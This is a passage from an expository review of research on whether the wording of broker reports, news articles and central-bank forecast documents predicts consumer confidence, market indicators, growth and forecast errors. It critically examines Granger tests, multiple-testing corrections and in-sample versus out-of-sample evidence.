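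Barbaglia and colleagues used this rule to correct for testing many horizons, 69 for GDP and 25 for each monthly indicator. For their out-of-sample forecasts, they used a single joint test across all horizons. The average of the forecasts from their six news measures significantly beat the benchmark for industrial production (p = 0.006), employment (0.010) and consumer prices (0.020), but not for GDP (0.143). Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to these four results keeps the adjusted p-values for the three significant ones below 0.03.

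The individual news measures did less well. Six measures and four indicators make 24 pairs, and five of these have p-values below 0.10, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The smallest p-value is 0.008, for news about the economy and employment. Multiplying it by 24 to correct for the number of tests gives 0.19, so none of the 24 results is significant after correction. Averaging the six forecasts worked better, and it didn't require the researchers to choose the best measure.

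Even the average may not have helped all the time. Barbaglia and colleagues found that news improved forecasts in some periods but added nothing to the economic data in others. If the same is true of broker reports, a 15-month test could fall entirely within a period when they help.

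## Does the signal extend to markets, business surveys and growth?

The broker index led American consumer confidence, but over the same 37 months it did not significantly lead stock market volatility, policy uncertainty, the cost of insuring debt or a survey of businesses. The archive is too short to test the index against economic growth. Researchers have tested growth against news instead, and found that the same emotion words help to explain past growth but add much less to forecasts that already use other economic data.

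### Three archives and six indicators

In their 2017 draft, Nyman and colleagues scored Reuters' London news from January 1996 to September 2014 and the Bank of England's internal market commentary from January 2000 to July 2010, as well as the broker reports. The Bank's commentary consisted of about 26 emails a month on the day's markets, each two or three pages long. Unlike brokers, the Bank's staff had no clients to encourage, so commercial motives should not have affected their tone.

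The group compared each archive with six indicators:

- the Michigan index
- the VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next 30 days
- an index of British economic policy uncertainty, which counts newspaper articles on the subject
- the premium on credit default swaps, which is the price of insuring debt against default
- a purchasing managers' survey, which asks companies whether they expect more or less business activity in twelve months
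- the Bank's own quarterly index of uncertainty in Britain, which combines seven measures, such as disagreement among forecasters about GDP.

The broker archive and the Bank's commentary overlap by only two months, June and July 2010. If one does better than the other, the reason may be the period it covers rather than who wrote it. Nyman and colleagues could have checked this for Reuters by repeating its tests on just the 37 months that the broker archive covers, but they report results only for the full period.

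### How the Granger test works

A Granger test checks whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another beyond that series' own past. For the broker index and the Michigan index, the equation is

Michigan this month = a + b₁ × Michigan last month + b₂ × Michigan two months ago + c₁ × broker index last month + c₂ × broker index two months ago + error

If c₁ is clearly different from zero, the broker index "Granger-causes" the Michigan index. The term is misleading, because a falling barometer Granger-causes rain.

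Ordinary versions of the test can go wrong when series wander for long periods without returning to an average, as confidence indices do. For example, two unrelated series that both drift upwards can seem to predict each other. Nyman and colleagues therefore used a procedure that Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto published in 1995. They first found how many times they had to take differences of each series before it stopped wandering, which was once for the monthly broker and Michigan indices. They then chose how many past months, or lags, to include, and added more if the equation's errors still followed a pattern. Finally, they added one more lag to the equation, because the series needed differencing once, but left it out of the test. This extra lag, c₂ in the equation above, absorbs the effect of the wandering, so the test on c₁ is valid in large samples.

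The table gives the p-values from tests of whether each archive leads each indicator. Nyman and colleagues left two cells blank because the equations failed their checks.

| Indicator | Broker reports | Bank commentary | Reuters London news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan index | 0.00000000002 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| VIX | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Policy uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.052 | – |
| Credit default swaps | 0.60 | 0.085 | 0.30 |
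| Purchasing managers | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.0002 |
| Bank's uncertainty index | – | 0.00006 | 0.000005 |

Five of the 16 p-values are below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. In the opposite direction, from the indicators to the archives, only one of 16 is below 0.05. Wording therefore tends to move before the indicators rather than after them. Nyman and colleagues published a revised version of the study in 2021 and still conclude that the text helps predict other indicators of sentiment.

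The results for the Bank's commentary are weaker than they look. The only clear positive result is for the quarterly uncertainty index, where the test used six lags plus two extra and so had to estimate 17 coefficients from about 35 quarters of data. The published p-value of 0.00006 relies on a large-sample formula, and the usual small-sample version of the test gives about 0.005.

### Moving with markets, ahead of households

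The broker index predicts one indicator very well and the other four poorly. The correlations between monthly changes suggest why. With about 36 months of data, a correlation is significant only if it is above 0.33 or below −0.33.

| Change in indicator | Correlation with change in broker index, same month | Correlation with change in broker index one month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan index | 0.17 | 0.66 |
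| VIX | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Credit default swaps | −0.38 | 0.22 |
| Policy uncertainty | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Purchasing managers | 0.44 | 0.18 |

When brokers became gloomier, expected volatility (measured by the VIX) and the cost of insuring debt rose in the same month, and companies became less optimistic. Only households became less optimistic a month later. A same-month link doesn't help forecast the VIX, because anyone can look up its current value at any time.

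This pattern is consistent with the broker index only passing on market news, which reaches households a few weeks later. Nyman and colleagues can't rule this out, because each of their equations contains only two series. Reuters' London news provides some evidence against it. Changes in the Reuters index have the same correlation with changes in the VIX as changes in the broker index do (−0.37), but they correlate only weakly with the next month's change in the Michigan index, although the Reuters correlations cover a much longer period.

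Broker reports may still contain information about markets or business, despite the four failures. A lead would have to be strong to show up in 37 months, and the result for the purchasing managers' survey was fairly close to significant, with a p-value of 0.10. The policy uncertainty index is also British, while the reports cover all the major economies. When Nyman and colleagues repeated the tests on monthly changes, one broker result, apparently the one for policy uncertainty, was significant with a p-value of 0.0068. The same pair had a p-value of 0.92 in levels, so the new result is probably due to chance. The equation for changes in the Michigan index failed its checks, so the most impressive result, the one for that index in levels, can't be compared with a result for changes.

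### Two in a hundred billion

A p-value of 0.00000000002 means that if the broker index were useless and every assumption of the test were true, a result this strong would occur about once in 50 billion attempts. With 37 months of data, a wrong assumption is far more likely.

The large-sample formula makes the p-value far too small for so few observations. Two of the 37 months supply only lags, which leaves 35 for an equation with five coefficients. The small-sample version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, which is 10,000 times larger but still tiny. Multiplying it by 16, the number of tests, would not change the conclusion. The test statistic also implies that last month's broker index accounted for about 60% of the variation in the Michigan index that the other terms left unexplained. That is remarkably high for an index with so much random error of its own.

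The choice of lags is another weak point. The group's rule was to choose the number with the lowest Akaike score, which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra coefficient. In his thesis, Nyman tried one to ten lags for this pair. Ten lags had the lowest score, 0.859, and one lag scored 1.580, but the test used one. This was sensible, because ten lags would mean estimating 21 coefficients from 27 months, but it departed from the rule. It would be good to know whether the result holds with two or three lags.

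Much of the evidence may also come from a single episode. The Michigan index fell steeply in the summer of 2011, during the dispute over the US debt ceiling, and then recovered. In levels, the broker index has a correlation of 0.87 with the next month's Michigan reading and 0.66 with the same month's. Two series that share one deep trough will correlate highly even if they have little else in common. The correlation between changes, also 0.66, is better evidence because a slow recovery contributes little to it.

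A dating mistake could also produce a lead of exactly one month. If someone had labelled each Michigan reading a month late, the index would appear to lead the survey even if the two moved together. The dates of the broker reports are probably right, because the index moves with the VIX and with Reuters news in the same month. The published correlations don't allow a similar check of the Michigan dates, but someone could check them in an afternoon by rerunning the test with freshly downloaded data.

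### News before the crash

Unlike the broker archive, the other two archives cover the financial crisis. From July 2003 to June 2007 the Reuters index was high and fairly steady. In June 2007 it fell more than three standard deviations below its average for those years, and by August it was six below. The index of the Bank's commentary fell by a similar amount in January 2008, two months before the investment bank Bear Stearns failed and eight months before Lehman Brothers did.

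Markets were already in turmoil in the second half of 2007, and a central banker could have seen that in prices, so these dates alone do not show that the wording gave an early warning. A more useful test is whether the wording changed before prices did. Neither archive has a significant lead over the VIX. The abstract of Nyman's thesis reports evidence of causality from relative sentiment to the VIX, but the p-values in the thesis are 0.40 for American Reuters news, 0.18 for broker reports and 0.092 for the Bank's commentary.

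The index built from American Reuters news did better at predicting broader measures of financial stress. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's stress index combines 18 weekly series, mostly interest rates and the gaps between them, and the Cleveland Federal Reserve's combines 11 daily series from four kinds of market. *Measuring Financial Sentiment to Predict Financial Instability* reports that the news index Granger-caused both between 1996 and 2014.

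Nyman and colleagues also tried to measure how far the news concentrated on a few subjects. They sorted each month's London articles into topics by their vocabulary and calculated the entropy,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of articles on topic i. If 1,000 articles are spread evenly over ten topics, the entropy is ln(10), or 2.30. If one topic grows to 550 articles and the other nine shrink to 50 each, it falls to 1.68. A low figure means that journalists are writing about the same things, which the group calls consensus.

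Entropy was low from March 2006 to March 2008, which Nyman and colleagues describe as an excited consensus about a new era in finance. Their own reading of the articles partly contradicts this, because when consensus peaked in mid-2007, the largest topic was weak credit and economic uncertainty, so journalists were by then agreeing about the problem. Entropy led the policy uncertainty index (p = 0.027) and the Bank's uncertainty index (p = 0.000009), but not the VIX (p = 0.12).

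### Growth in the United States and Britain

The Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters has polled economists on US growth every quarter since 1968. *Measuring Financial Sentiment* uses the survey's consensus forecast as the benchmark for 74 quarters, from spring 1996 to autumn 2014. The first regression explains each quarter's growth with the forecast economists made in the previous quarter. The second adds the previous quarter's index of American Reuters news. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

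| | Consensus only | Consensus and Reuters index |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on consensus | 1.123 (0.292) | 0.829 (0.304) |
| Weight on Reuters index | – | 0.765 (0.299) |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0.159 | 0.219 |
| Residual standard error | 2.469 | 2.379 |

The weight on the Reuters index is 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the wording adds something to the economists' numbers. The paper describes the rise in adjusted R-squared as a 38% gain, but the typical error falls by less than 4%, from 2.47 to 2.38 percentage points of annualised growth, which a user of the forecasts would barely notice.

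Both regressions are also in-sample, with weights that depend on all 74 quarters, including the collapse of late 2008. The comparison favors the Reuters index because it uses news from the whole quarter, while economists return their answers around the middle. The index therefore includes about six weeks of events that the economists hadn't seen. A fairer test would use only news published up to the survey's deadline.

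Share prices are again the obvious rival explanation, since they fall before many recessions and journalists report on them every day. Nyman's thesis includes an equation for US growth from late 1996 to 2014 with both asset prices and the Reuters index, and reports that the index has significant explanatory power for growth. Including asset prices is the right kind of control, but this equation is also fitted to past data.

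For Britain, Nyman and colleagues built a model of five monthly series: the London news index, share prices, the Bank of England's interest rate, employment and industrial production. Each series depends on the previous three months of all five. They then simulated a fall in sentiment of 2.5 standard deviations, the difference between its averages in 2005–06 and 2011–12. Share prices move by up to 7.28%, and the effects last almost 20 months. Their draft gives 1.24% for employment and 0.25% for industrial production, but the two figures may have been swapped. An American study the group uses for comparison found a larger effect on production (1.1%) than on employment (0.35%).

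The results hardly change when the news index comes last in the model, an order that attributes any movement within the same month to the other series first. Even so, the model can't separate the effect of gloomy news from the effect of whatever made the news gloomy. For example, it has no measure of credit, so it can't account directly for banks cutting their lending after 2007.

### Half a million newspaper articles

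Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019), in *Making text count*, ran a much harder test on the same two word lists. They collected 489,248 business and economy articles published in the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Daily Mail* between 1990 and January 2019, and turned them into 15 measures. One was the balance of anxiety and excitement words. The others included the Harvard and Loughran-McDonald lists, counts of "uncertain", and a "financial stability" list that Ricardo Correa and colleagues had compiled from central banks' reports.

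The anxiety and excitement words were a poor early signal of confidence. The table compares how well they and the financial stability list correlate with indicators three months later.

| Indicator | Anxiety and excitement | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence (GfK) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Business confidence (OECD) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Business confidence (Lloyds) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Business activity (Lloyds) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
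| Purchasing managers | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The 0.1 for consumer confidence is the lowest figure among the ten sentiment measures, and consumer confidence is where the broker index succeeded. The stability list has an advantage because it contains words such as "sluggish" that describe the economy directly. The London group left such words out on purpose, and the omission seems to hurt forecasts.

Kalamara and colleagues then made forecasts three, six and nine months ahead for nine indicators, including GDP, unemployment, consumer prices and household consumption. Each forecast used only the previous 36 months of data. The equation was

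indicator in h months = a + b × last month's indicator + c × this month's text measure

and the benchmark was the same equation without the text. It uses last month's indicator because this month's figure isn't out yet.

Many of the text measures improved forecasts of GDP and other parts of the real economy relative to this simple benchmark. They barely improved forecasts of the two indices of financial conditions, which is consistent with the broker index's failure with the VIX and credit default swaps. Few measures reduced the typical error by as much as 20% for any indicator.

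A tougher benchmark removed most of these gains. Kalamara and colleagues summarised 33 economic series, such as output, house prices and business expectations, in two numbers and added them to both equations. Very few text measures then improved forecasts of any indicator consistently across newspapers and horizons. The anxiety and excitement words did better than most, as did the financial stability and Loughran-McDonald lists, but that doesn't make them reliable forecasters. Kalamara and colleagues suggest that these lists capture financial information that the 33 series mostly lack.

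In the same study, Kalamara and colleagues regressed past British GDP on each measure in turn, and all but two of the measures were significant at the 1% level. A significant result in an in-sample regression like the one with the Professional Forecasters therefore proves little, because almost any reasonable word list can produce one.

### Thousands of words instead of two lists

The best results came when Kalamara and colleagues counted 9,660 terms separately, including phrases of up to three words, and used statistical models to weight each term instead of adding the words up into one score. Two of the models, a neural network and ridge regression, did consistently well. Ridge regression can handle more terms than months of data because it keeps all the weights small.

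A neural network using the *Daily Mail* forecast GDP three months ahead with a typical error of 0.80, a third lower than the simple benchmark's 1.19. Many other combinations of model and indicator also cut the error by 30% or more. Unlike the gains from single word lists, these gains largely remained when measured against the tougher benchmark with 33 series. Improvements appeared with all three newspapers, though they were not statistically significant for every combination of newspaper, indicator and horizon.

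Nyman and Ormerod avoided this kind of free fitting on principle. Kalamara and colleagues tested the models only on later months, and they reduced look-ahead bias by taking the terms from existing dictionaries rather than from the newspapers. Some hindsight probably remains, since several of the dictionaries date from after the crisis.

### Gains that arrive in crises

Most of the improvement in the British GDP forecasts came during the financial crisis. In ordinary years, the models that used text did about as well as the benchmark without it. The best of the simpler word measures showed the same pattern. Barbaglia and colleagues found similarly uneven gains with American newspapers.

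A plausible reason is that next quarter's growth looks much like last quarter's in a normal year, so an equation based on past growth does well. When the economy turns suddenly, official figures are weeks out of date, while newspapers report closures and bank failures the next morning. Forecasts also matter most at such times, so a method that helps only in crises can still be useful. Such a method is hard to test, though, because British data from 1990 to 2019 contain only one financial crisis on that scale. A model's average accuracy over 20 years of forecasts may depend on how well it did in about 18 months.

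The 15-month Michigan test doesn't fit this pattern, because the broker index did better than the economists when the United States had no financial crisis. In quiet times, analysts may write things that newspapers leave out, or households' survey answers may be easier to predict than GDP. The index may also have been lucky. The newspaper results make luck somewhat more likely, because they come from much longer tests and show smaller gains for the same words.

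Results from newspapers can't settle the matter, because newspapers are a different kind of text from broker reports. A *Daily Mirror* article on a factory closure may use "fear" and "threat" to hold the reader's attention, while an analyst may use them to describe a risk to profits. The financial stability list might also do better than the anxiety and excitement words on broker reports, since central bankers and analysts write in a similar style. This would be easy to test on the existing archive.

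Testing whether the broker index predicts growth would take a much longer archive. The current one covers only 12 complete quarters, and a test like Kalamara and colleagues' would use 36 of its 37 months before making its first forecast. If the broker index were as closely related to US growth as the Reuters index was, its weight would be only about 1.0 standard errors above zero (2.6 × √(12 / 74)), too little to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a link, a researcher would need about 90 quarters of reports, or more than 22 years.

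## Do forecasters' words add anything to their own numbers?

Nyman and Ormerod compared brokers' words with the forecasts of a different group, the economists in Reuters' polls. Central banks and research institutes publish commentary and numerical forecasts in the same report, and some have done so for decades. If a report's tone predicts the error in its own forecast, the forecasters included information in the text that they left out of the number. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seem to have done this before bad years in particular. The evidence from Britain and Germany is more limited but points the same way.

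### Predicting the error

The error is the outcome minus the forecast. If forecasters predict growth of 2% and the economy grows by 3%, the error is +1. The basic test is a regression of the error on tone:

error = a + b × tone

Tone is usually a count of positive words minus negative ones. For growth, a positive b means the economy tends to beat the forecast when the text is cheerful and fall short when it is gloomy.

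Researchers use tone to predict forecast errors rather than growth because a report's text and its forecast usually agree. Suppose economists forecast 3% growth in good times and 1% in bad times, are right on average in both, and write more cheerfully when they forecast 3%. Tone then predicts growth well, but a reader who has the forecasts learns nothing more about growth from it. The errors average zero whatever the tone, so b is zero.

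A looser version also lets the data choose the weight on the forecast:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × tone

Here the tone adds something if c differs from zero, which is the same idea as in an encompassing test.

Economists call a forecast inefficient if its error is predictable in this way, because the forecasters could have made their squared errors smaller. An inefficient forecast isn't always a mistake. Suppose growth will be 2.5% unless there is a recession, in which case output will fall by 2.5%. The most likely outcome is 2.5% whether the chance of a recession is 5% or 20%, and a forecaster may reasonably publish that. But the average outcome is 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × (−2.5), or 2.25%, when the chance is 5%, and 1.5% when it is 20%. If the text gets gloomier as the risk rises and the forecast stays at 2.5%, the average error goes from −0.25 to −1, and b is positive.

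### A word list for the Federal Reserve

Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, Federal Reserve staff write a forecast and a commentary on it. Until 2010 the document was called the Greenbook, and the public could read it only after five years. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2021), in *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts*, scored the outlook sections of about 360 documents from January 1970 to December 2009. Over that period the sections grew from around 2,000 words to around 9,000.

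The word list comes from the Harvard dictionary and includes only words that appear in the Greenbooks. It excludes words that mean something else in an economic forecast. "Fed" is on Harvard's negative list because of the phrase "fed up", but in a Greenbook it nearly always means the Federal Reserve. "Interest" usually refers to interest rates. "Demean" and "hedge" are also excluded. The final list has 231 positive and 102 negative words.

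Unlike the London group, they kept words that describe the economy directly, such as "recession", "slump" and "sluggish". Keeping these words matters less here than in a test on growth itself, because the staff's forecast also reflects a recession that has already begun. The pruning was imperfect, since "particular" and "pretty" are still on the positive list.

Each word's weight depends on how often it appears in the current Greenbook compared with the previous 40, so an unusual word counts for more than a routine one. Ignoring words that follow a negation made little difference (the two versions have a correlation of 0.98), but the choice of word list made a large one. Tone had a correlation of only 0.16 with a version built from Loughran and McDonald's lists, far lower than in the London group's similar comparison.

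### What the Greenbook's tone predicted

Tone was higher when the staff forecast faster growth, falling unemployment and lower inflation, so the text was broadly consistent with the numbers. Tone also predicted errors in the growth and unemployment forecasts. After a cheerful text, growth tended to be higher than forecast and unemployment lower, at horizons from one quarter to four. Tone did not predict the average error for inflation.

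The average effect is small. For growth, the R-squared is 0.03 one quarter ahead and 0.04 four quarters ahead. The staff's four-quarter forecasts typically missed by 3.4 percentage points when uncertainty about the economy was in its highest 25% and by 1.5 points otherwise, or about 2.1 points overall. An R-squared of 0.04 means a correlation of 0.2, so when tone was one standard deviation above average, growth beat the forecast by roughly 0.2 × 2.1, or 0.4 points. Correcting every forecast for tone would have reduced the typical miss by only 2%.

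The tone of a single Greenbook is noisy, partly because the writers change and many of the words describe revisions since the last document. Sharpe and colleagues so also estimated a slow-moving trend in tone. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the trend explains 12% of the variance in growth errors and 14% of the variance in unemployment errors.

Most of the effect is in bad outcomes. This result comes from quantile regression, which predicts a chosen point in the range of errors, such as the 10th percentile, instead of the average. Only one forecast in ten has an error below the 10th percentile. When tone fell, the 10th percentile for growth fell about twice as much as the average error did, while the 90th percentile hardly moved. Gloomy text was therefore a sign that growth might be far below the forecast, but cheerful text did not predict a boom. The pattern was reversed for unemployment,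 where the bad outcome is a high number. For inflation, gloomy text went with larger errors in both directions.

The table shows the share of the variation in four-quarter growth that the forecast explains alone and together with the trend in tone. Blue Chip is a survey of more than 50 private forecasters, with results from 1980 onward.

| Forecast | Forecast alone | Forecast and trend in tone |
|---|---|---|
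| Federal Reserve staff, 2.5% or more | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Federal Reserve staff, below 2.5% | about 0 | 0.31 |
| Blue Chip consensus, 2.5% or more | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Blue Chip consensus, below 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When the staff forecast weak growth, their number was almost no help in predicting how weak it would be, and the tone of the text was a much better guide. The same was true of the private forecasters. Each Greenbook is paired with Blue Chip answers published up to a month later, so the private forecasters had all the public data that the staff had. They could not read the Greenbook, yet its tone predicted their errors about as well as it predicted the staff's. So the result can't come only from a quirk in how the staff produced their numbers.

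The 360 documents provide fewer than 360 independent observations, because the four-quarter forecasts overlap and 40 years contain only 40 separate four-quarter periods. If tone matters mainly before downturns, the result depends on the seven US recessions in those years.

### Does the gain hold out of sample?

For growth and unemployment, the published results are all in-sample. Sharpe and colleagues ran an out-of-sample test only for share prices. They used the first 64 Greenbooks to estimate the equation and made forecasts from June 1975 onwards. The trend in tone helped predict the return on the S&P 500 over the following three, six and twelve months. In the full sample, a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations in the trend was associated with a return 9 percentage points higher over the next year.

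Share prices are hard to predict, so this result is surprisingly strong, and the trend may be part of the reason. The model used to estimate the trend separates lasting changes in tone from passing ones. Models of this kind often use the whole series, and it is unclear from the description whether the trend at each date depends only on the Greenbooks written by then. If it also depends on later ones, the test suffers from look-ahead bias.

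In an earlier draft they used a weighted average of current and past tone, which avoids this problem. With that average, the R-squared for four-quarter growth errors was 0.07, compared with 0.12 in the later version. In periods of high uncertainty, forecast and trend together explained 37% of the variation in growth in the earlier draft and 58% in the later one. A better estimate of the trend could account for some of that improvement. The results for raw tone are safer, but they are weak.

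The journal version, *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts* (2023), keeps the main conclusion that tone predicts errors up to four quarters ahead. No investor could have used the Greenbook at the time. The committee's minutes, published a few weeks after each meeting, might have been a partial substitute, because their tone had a correlation of 0.51 with the Greenbook's. The tone of the short statement issued after a meeting had a correlation of only 0.04 with the Greenbook's.

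### The Bank of England's Inflation Reports

Clements and Reade (2020), in *Forecasting and forecast narratives*, measured the tone of the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Reports, which contained its forecasts, from February 1997 to August 2018. They labelled the 3,000 most common adverbs, adjectives and nouns as positive (+1), negative (−1) or neutral. Words such as "really" double the score of the word they modify, words such as "slightly" halve it, and "not" reverses it. A report's tone is its total score divided by its number of sentences.

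The method still makes obvious mistakes. It scores the sentence "Employment has recovered somewhat but unemployment remains elevated" at +1.5, with 0.5 from "recovered somewhat" and 1 from "elevated", so it treats high unemployment as positive.

Before testing the index, they converted it into the units of the variable they wanted to predict. For each report, they regressed growth in the previous ten quarters on tone and applied the result to the new report's tone. They then regressed the Bank's errors on this scaled tone and the Bank's own forecast, at each horizon from the current quarter to seven quarters ahead.

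For growth, the weight on tone is 0.169 (standard error 0.041) in the current quarter and 0.186 (standard error 0.089) in the next. Beyond that, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For inflation, tone adds nothing at any horizon. Clements and Reade warn that testing eight horizons raises the chance of a false positive and that all their results are in-sample. Multiplying the p-values by 16, to correct for testing two variables at eight horizons each, leaves the current-quarter growth result at about 0.002 but raises the next-quarter one from about 0.04 to more than 0.6.

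The scaling also strengthens the current-quarter result for a reason that has little to do with words. It uses the last ten quarters of growth, so the scaled tone partly measures how fast the economy has been growing. The unscaled index is a cleaner test, and its current-quarter effect is still three standard errors above zero. Multiplying its p-value by 16 gives about 0.05. But at seven quarters ahead, its weight is negative and just significant, meaning that cheerful reports came before growth that fell short of the forecast. That could be chance, or the Bank may have been too optimistic late in booms.

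So the Bank's text probably added a little information about growth in the quarter already under way, whereas the trend in the Greenbook's tone was most useful a year ahead. Jones, Sinclair and Stekler (2018), in *A Textual Analysis of the Bank of England Growth Forecasts*, also turned the Bank's discussion of growth into scores. Foltas (2025), in *Quantifying Priorities in Business Cycle Reports*, counts both British studies among those that found information in the text that the point forecasts did not fully reflect.

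The Bank of England has since begun to examine its errors more systematically. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had recommended that staff highlight significant errors and their sources. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests the published forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficiency. Staff could easily add tone to these tests.

### German reports, paragraph by paragraph

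A single score for tone shows that forecasters were gloomy but not what they were gloomy about. In *Inefficient Forecast Narratives*, Foltas (2026) searched 19,300 paragraphs of German business cycle reports from 1998 to 2021 for subjects linked to forecast errors. He trained BERT, the language model that Lv used to find disclaimers, to classify each paragraph by whether the report's forecast of household consumption had been too low or too high. He then tested the model on paragraphs he had left out of the training.

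The correlation between the predicted and actual direction was highly significant but modest. If forecasts are too low half the time and the model predicts "too low" half the time, a correlation of 0.2 means that the model is right for 60% of paragraphs. Most paragraphs are probably unrelated to consumption, so we should expect a low average. The correlation was much higher for the 12.8% of paragraphs where the model gave its answer a probability of at least 85%.

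Foltas read 150 of these confident cases. When forecasters had underestimated consumption, the paragraphs often mentioned rising employment and wages, larger transfer payments, low inflation, tax cuts or government support in a crisis. When they had overestimated it, the paragraphs described the opposite conditions. The forecasters seem to have made their largest mistakes about changes that mainly affected poorer households. This makes economic sense because poorer people usually spend more of any extra income. A forecaster can act on this finding by assuming that households will spend more of the next rise in benefits.

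With thousands of paragraphs, high statistical significance is easy to get, but it overstates the evidence because every paragraph in a report shares the same forecast error, and 24 years contain only 24 annual figures for consumption. The shared error also means that if some paragraphs from a 2009 report are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can learn to associate the language of 2009 with that year's error. Keeping whole years together and testing on the latest ones would prevent this.

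In a 2025 paper, Foltas studied what forecasters chose to discuss in 349 reports that three German institutes published between 1970 and 2017. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, estimated how much of each report dealt with subjects such as inflation, investment or recession. Foltas then removed the long-run trends from these estimates and compared what was left with the business cycle.

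Around economic peaks, the forecasters emphasised inflation more than recession. Around troughs, they emphasised investment more than growth in general. Foltas suggests that forecasters miss recessions partly because they worry too much about inflation, and too little about growth, when central banks are raising interest rates. He cites a similar case in the United States, described by Herman Stekler and Hilary Symington. The Federal Reserve's committee saw risks to growth throughout 2007 but considered inflation the greater danger until October 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed.

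Foltas's explanation is plausible, but five German recessions are too few to establish it. He also chose the topic model's settings so that its topics would fit the institutes' point forecasts as closely as possible. That is a sensible way to measure what the forecasters meant, but it favours text that repeats the numbers and isn't designed to find information they lack.

### Are the forecasters' own words special?

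Forecasters' reports would have no special value if newspaper articles predicted the errors equally well. In *The Impact of Sentiment on Judgement and Econometric Model Based Forecasts*, Kabiri, Landon-Lane and colleagues (2023) measured the tone of 3.3 million Reuters articles using a refined version of the London group's word lists. They then tested whether this tone predicts errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members mix statistical models with judgement.

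The tests cover five indicators (industrial production, consumer prices, unemployment and two interest rates) one to four quarters ahead, from 2007 to early 2020. Each regression includes recent economic data as well as tone. Tone has a p-value below 0.10 in five of the 20 cases, compared with about two expected by chance. Four of those five cases are three or four quarters ahead, so Kabiri and colleagues conclude that the forecasters use the mood of the news well in the short run but less well further ahead.

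The evidence for that is weak. The smallest of the 20 p-values is 0.0076, for unemployment three quarters ahead, and multiplying it by 20 to account for the number of tests gives 0.15. Oddly, the coefficient is positive, so unemployment came out higher than forecast after cheerful news, whereas it came out lower after cheerful Greenbooks. The results for short-term interest rates also conflict, since rates came out higher than private forecasters had expected after cheerful Greenbooks but lower after cheerful news.

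They also added tone to statistical models and tested them out of sample. The best of the eight models included tone in seven of ten cases at one and three months ahead, and in four of ten at six and twelve months. That total of 11 out of 20 is hardly more than the half or so we would expect if tone were worthless, because four of the eight models include it. Several of the winning models also use the official dates of recessions, which economists settle only long afterwards.

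These results don't show that forecasters' own words are better than journalists', because the two studies cover different periods and use different word lists. A fair comparison would require scoring Greenbooks and news from the same weeks and putting both scores in one regression.

### Caution, risk or chance?

One explanation is that forecasters change their numbers too slowly. Suppose bad news should lower a forecast from 3% to 2%, but the staff lower it to 2.5% now and plan to cut again later. The text may already reflect all the news. The latest revision, −0.5 percentage points, would then predict the coming error as well as the tone does. Sharpe and colleagues added the latest revision to their regressions, and the effect of tone didn't change. Adding the recent return on shares somewhat weakened the average effect of raw tone on growth errors, but not its effect on the worst outcomes.

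A second test, using the British reports, is whether the Bank changes its tone before it changes its forecasts. Clements and Reade found no sign of this for growth or inflation, although analysts who cover individual companies do seem to change their words first. Slow revision of the forecasts therefore explains little of what the central banks' texts add.

Forecasters may also be cautious about predicting a recession. Such a prediction makes headlines if it leaks or is published, and embarrasses the forecaster if it turns out wrong, whereas a paragraph about weak orders doesn't commit the forecaster to a prediction. Economists rarely forecast a fall in output before a recession has begun. Clements and Reade suggest that forecasters may be more candid in words, or may consider a risk too speculative to include in the number.

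This is hard to separate from the third possibility, that the number gives the most likely outcome and the text describes the risks around it, as in the recession example. According to *The FOMC versus the Staff* (Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen, 2023), many economists believe that the Greenbook's forecasts give the most likely outcome. The errors fit this explanation, since gloomy text preceded some very bad outcomes while the good outcomes stayed about as good as before.

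Filippou and colleagues found something similar in 77 pairs of Greenbooks and transcripts of the committee's meetings, from 1979 to 2017. They measured how much the speakers and writers discussed risk and how positive they sounded. For growth and unemployment, the policymakers' words added most at the extremes of the range of outcomes. Christina and David Romer had earlier concluded that the policymakers' numerical forecasts added nothing useful to the staff's, but their discussion of risk apparently did.

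Two findings complicate this explanation. When Sharpe and colleagues controlled for general economic uncertainty or financial conditions, tone predicted good and bad surprises for growth about equally. Some of tone's ability to predict bad outcomes must therefore overlap with those measures, while the rest concerns growth in general. They also found no link between gloomy text and a longer downside tail in the probabilities that members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters assign to different growth rates. But those forecasters may not have shared the staff's worries.

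The remaining explanation is chance, which can't be ruled out. The researchers chose their word lists long after most of the outcomes had occurred, the choice of list changes the Greenbook index almost completely, and nearly all the tests are in-sample. But the result is broadly the same for growth in the United States and Britain, and for consumption in Germany, with three different methods. It is more likely that forecasters' texts contain something their numbers omit, chiefly about how badly things could go, and that the published estimates overstate how much the texts add.

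A reader who finds a gloomy text beside an ordinary growth forecast should therefore lower the bottom of the range of plausible outcomes by more than the central forecast. The same test would suit broker reports, because many banks publish growth forecasts with the text, and a researcher could compare each bank's tone with its forecast errors. The archive from 2010 to 2013 would be a poor place to start, however, because the Greenbook's tone was most useful when growth was weak, and the archive contains no American recession.

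## What do language models add?

A language model takes word order and context into account, so it avoids many of the mistakes that word lists make. Researchers have used such models to show that the text of analysts' reports helps predict errors in the analysts' profit forecasts and later changes to their target prices. Those studies concern individual companies, and the best evidence for whole economies comes from newspapers. In Switzerland, an index built with a language model reduced the typical error of GDP forecasts by 12 to 22%, while a word list applied to the same articles reduced it by 7% at most. But most of these tests use models trained on text written after the events being predicted.

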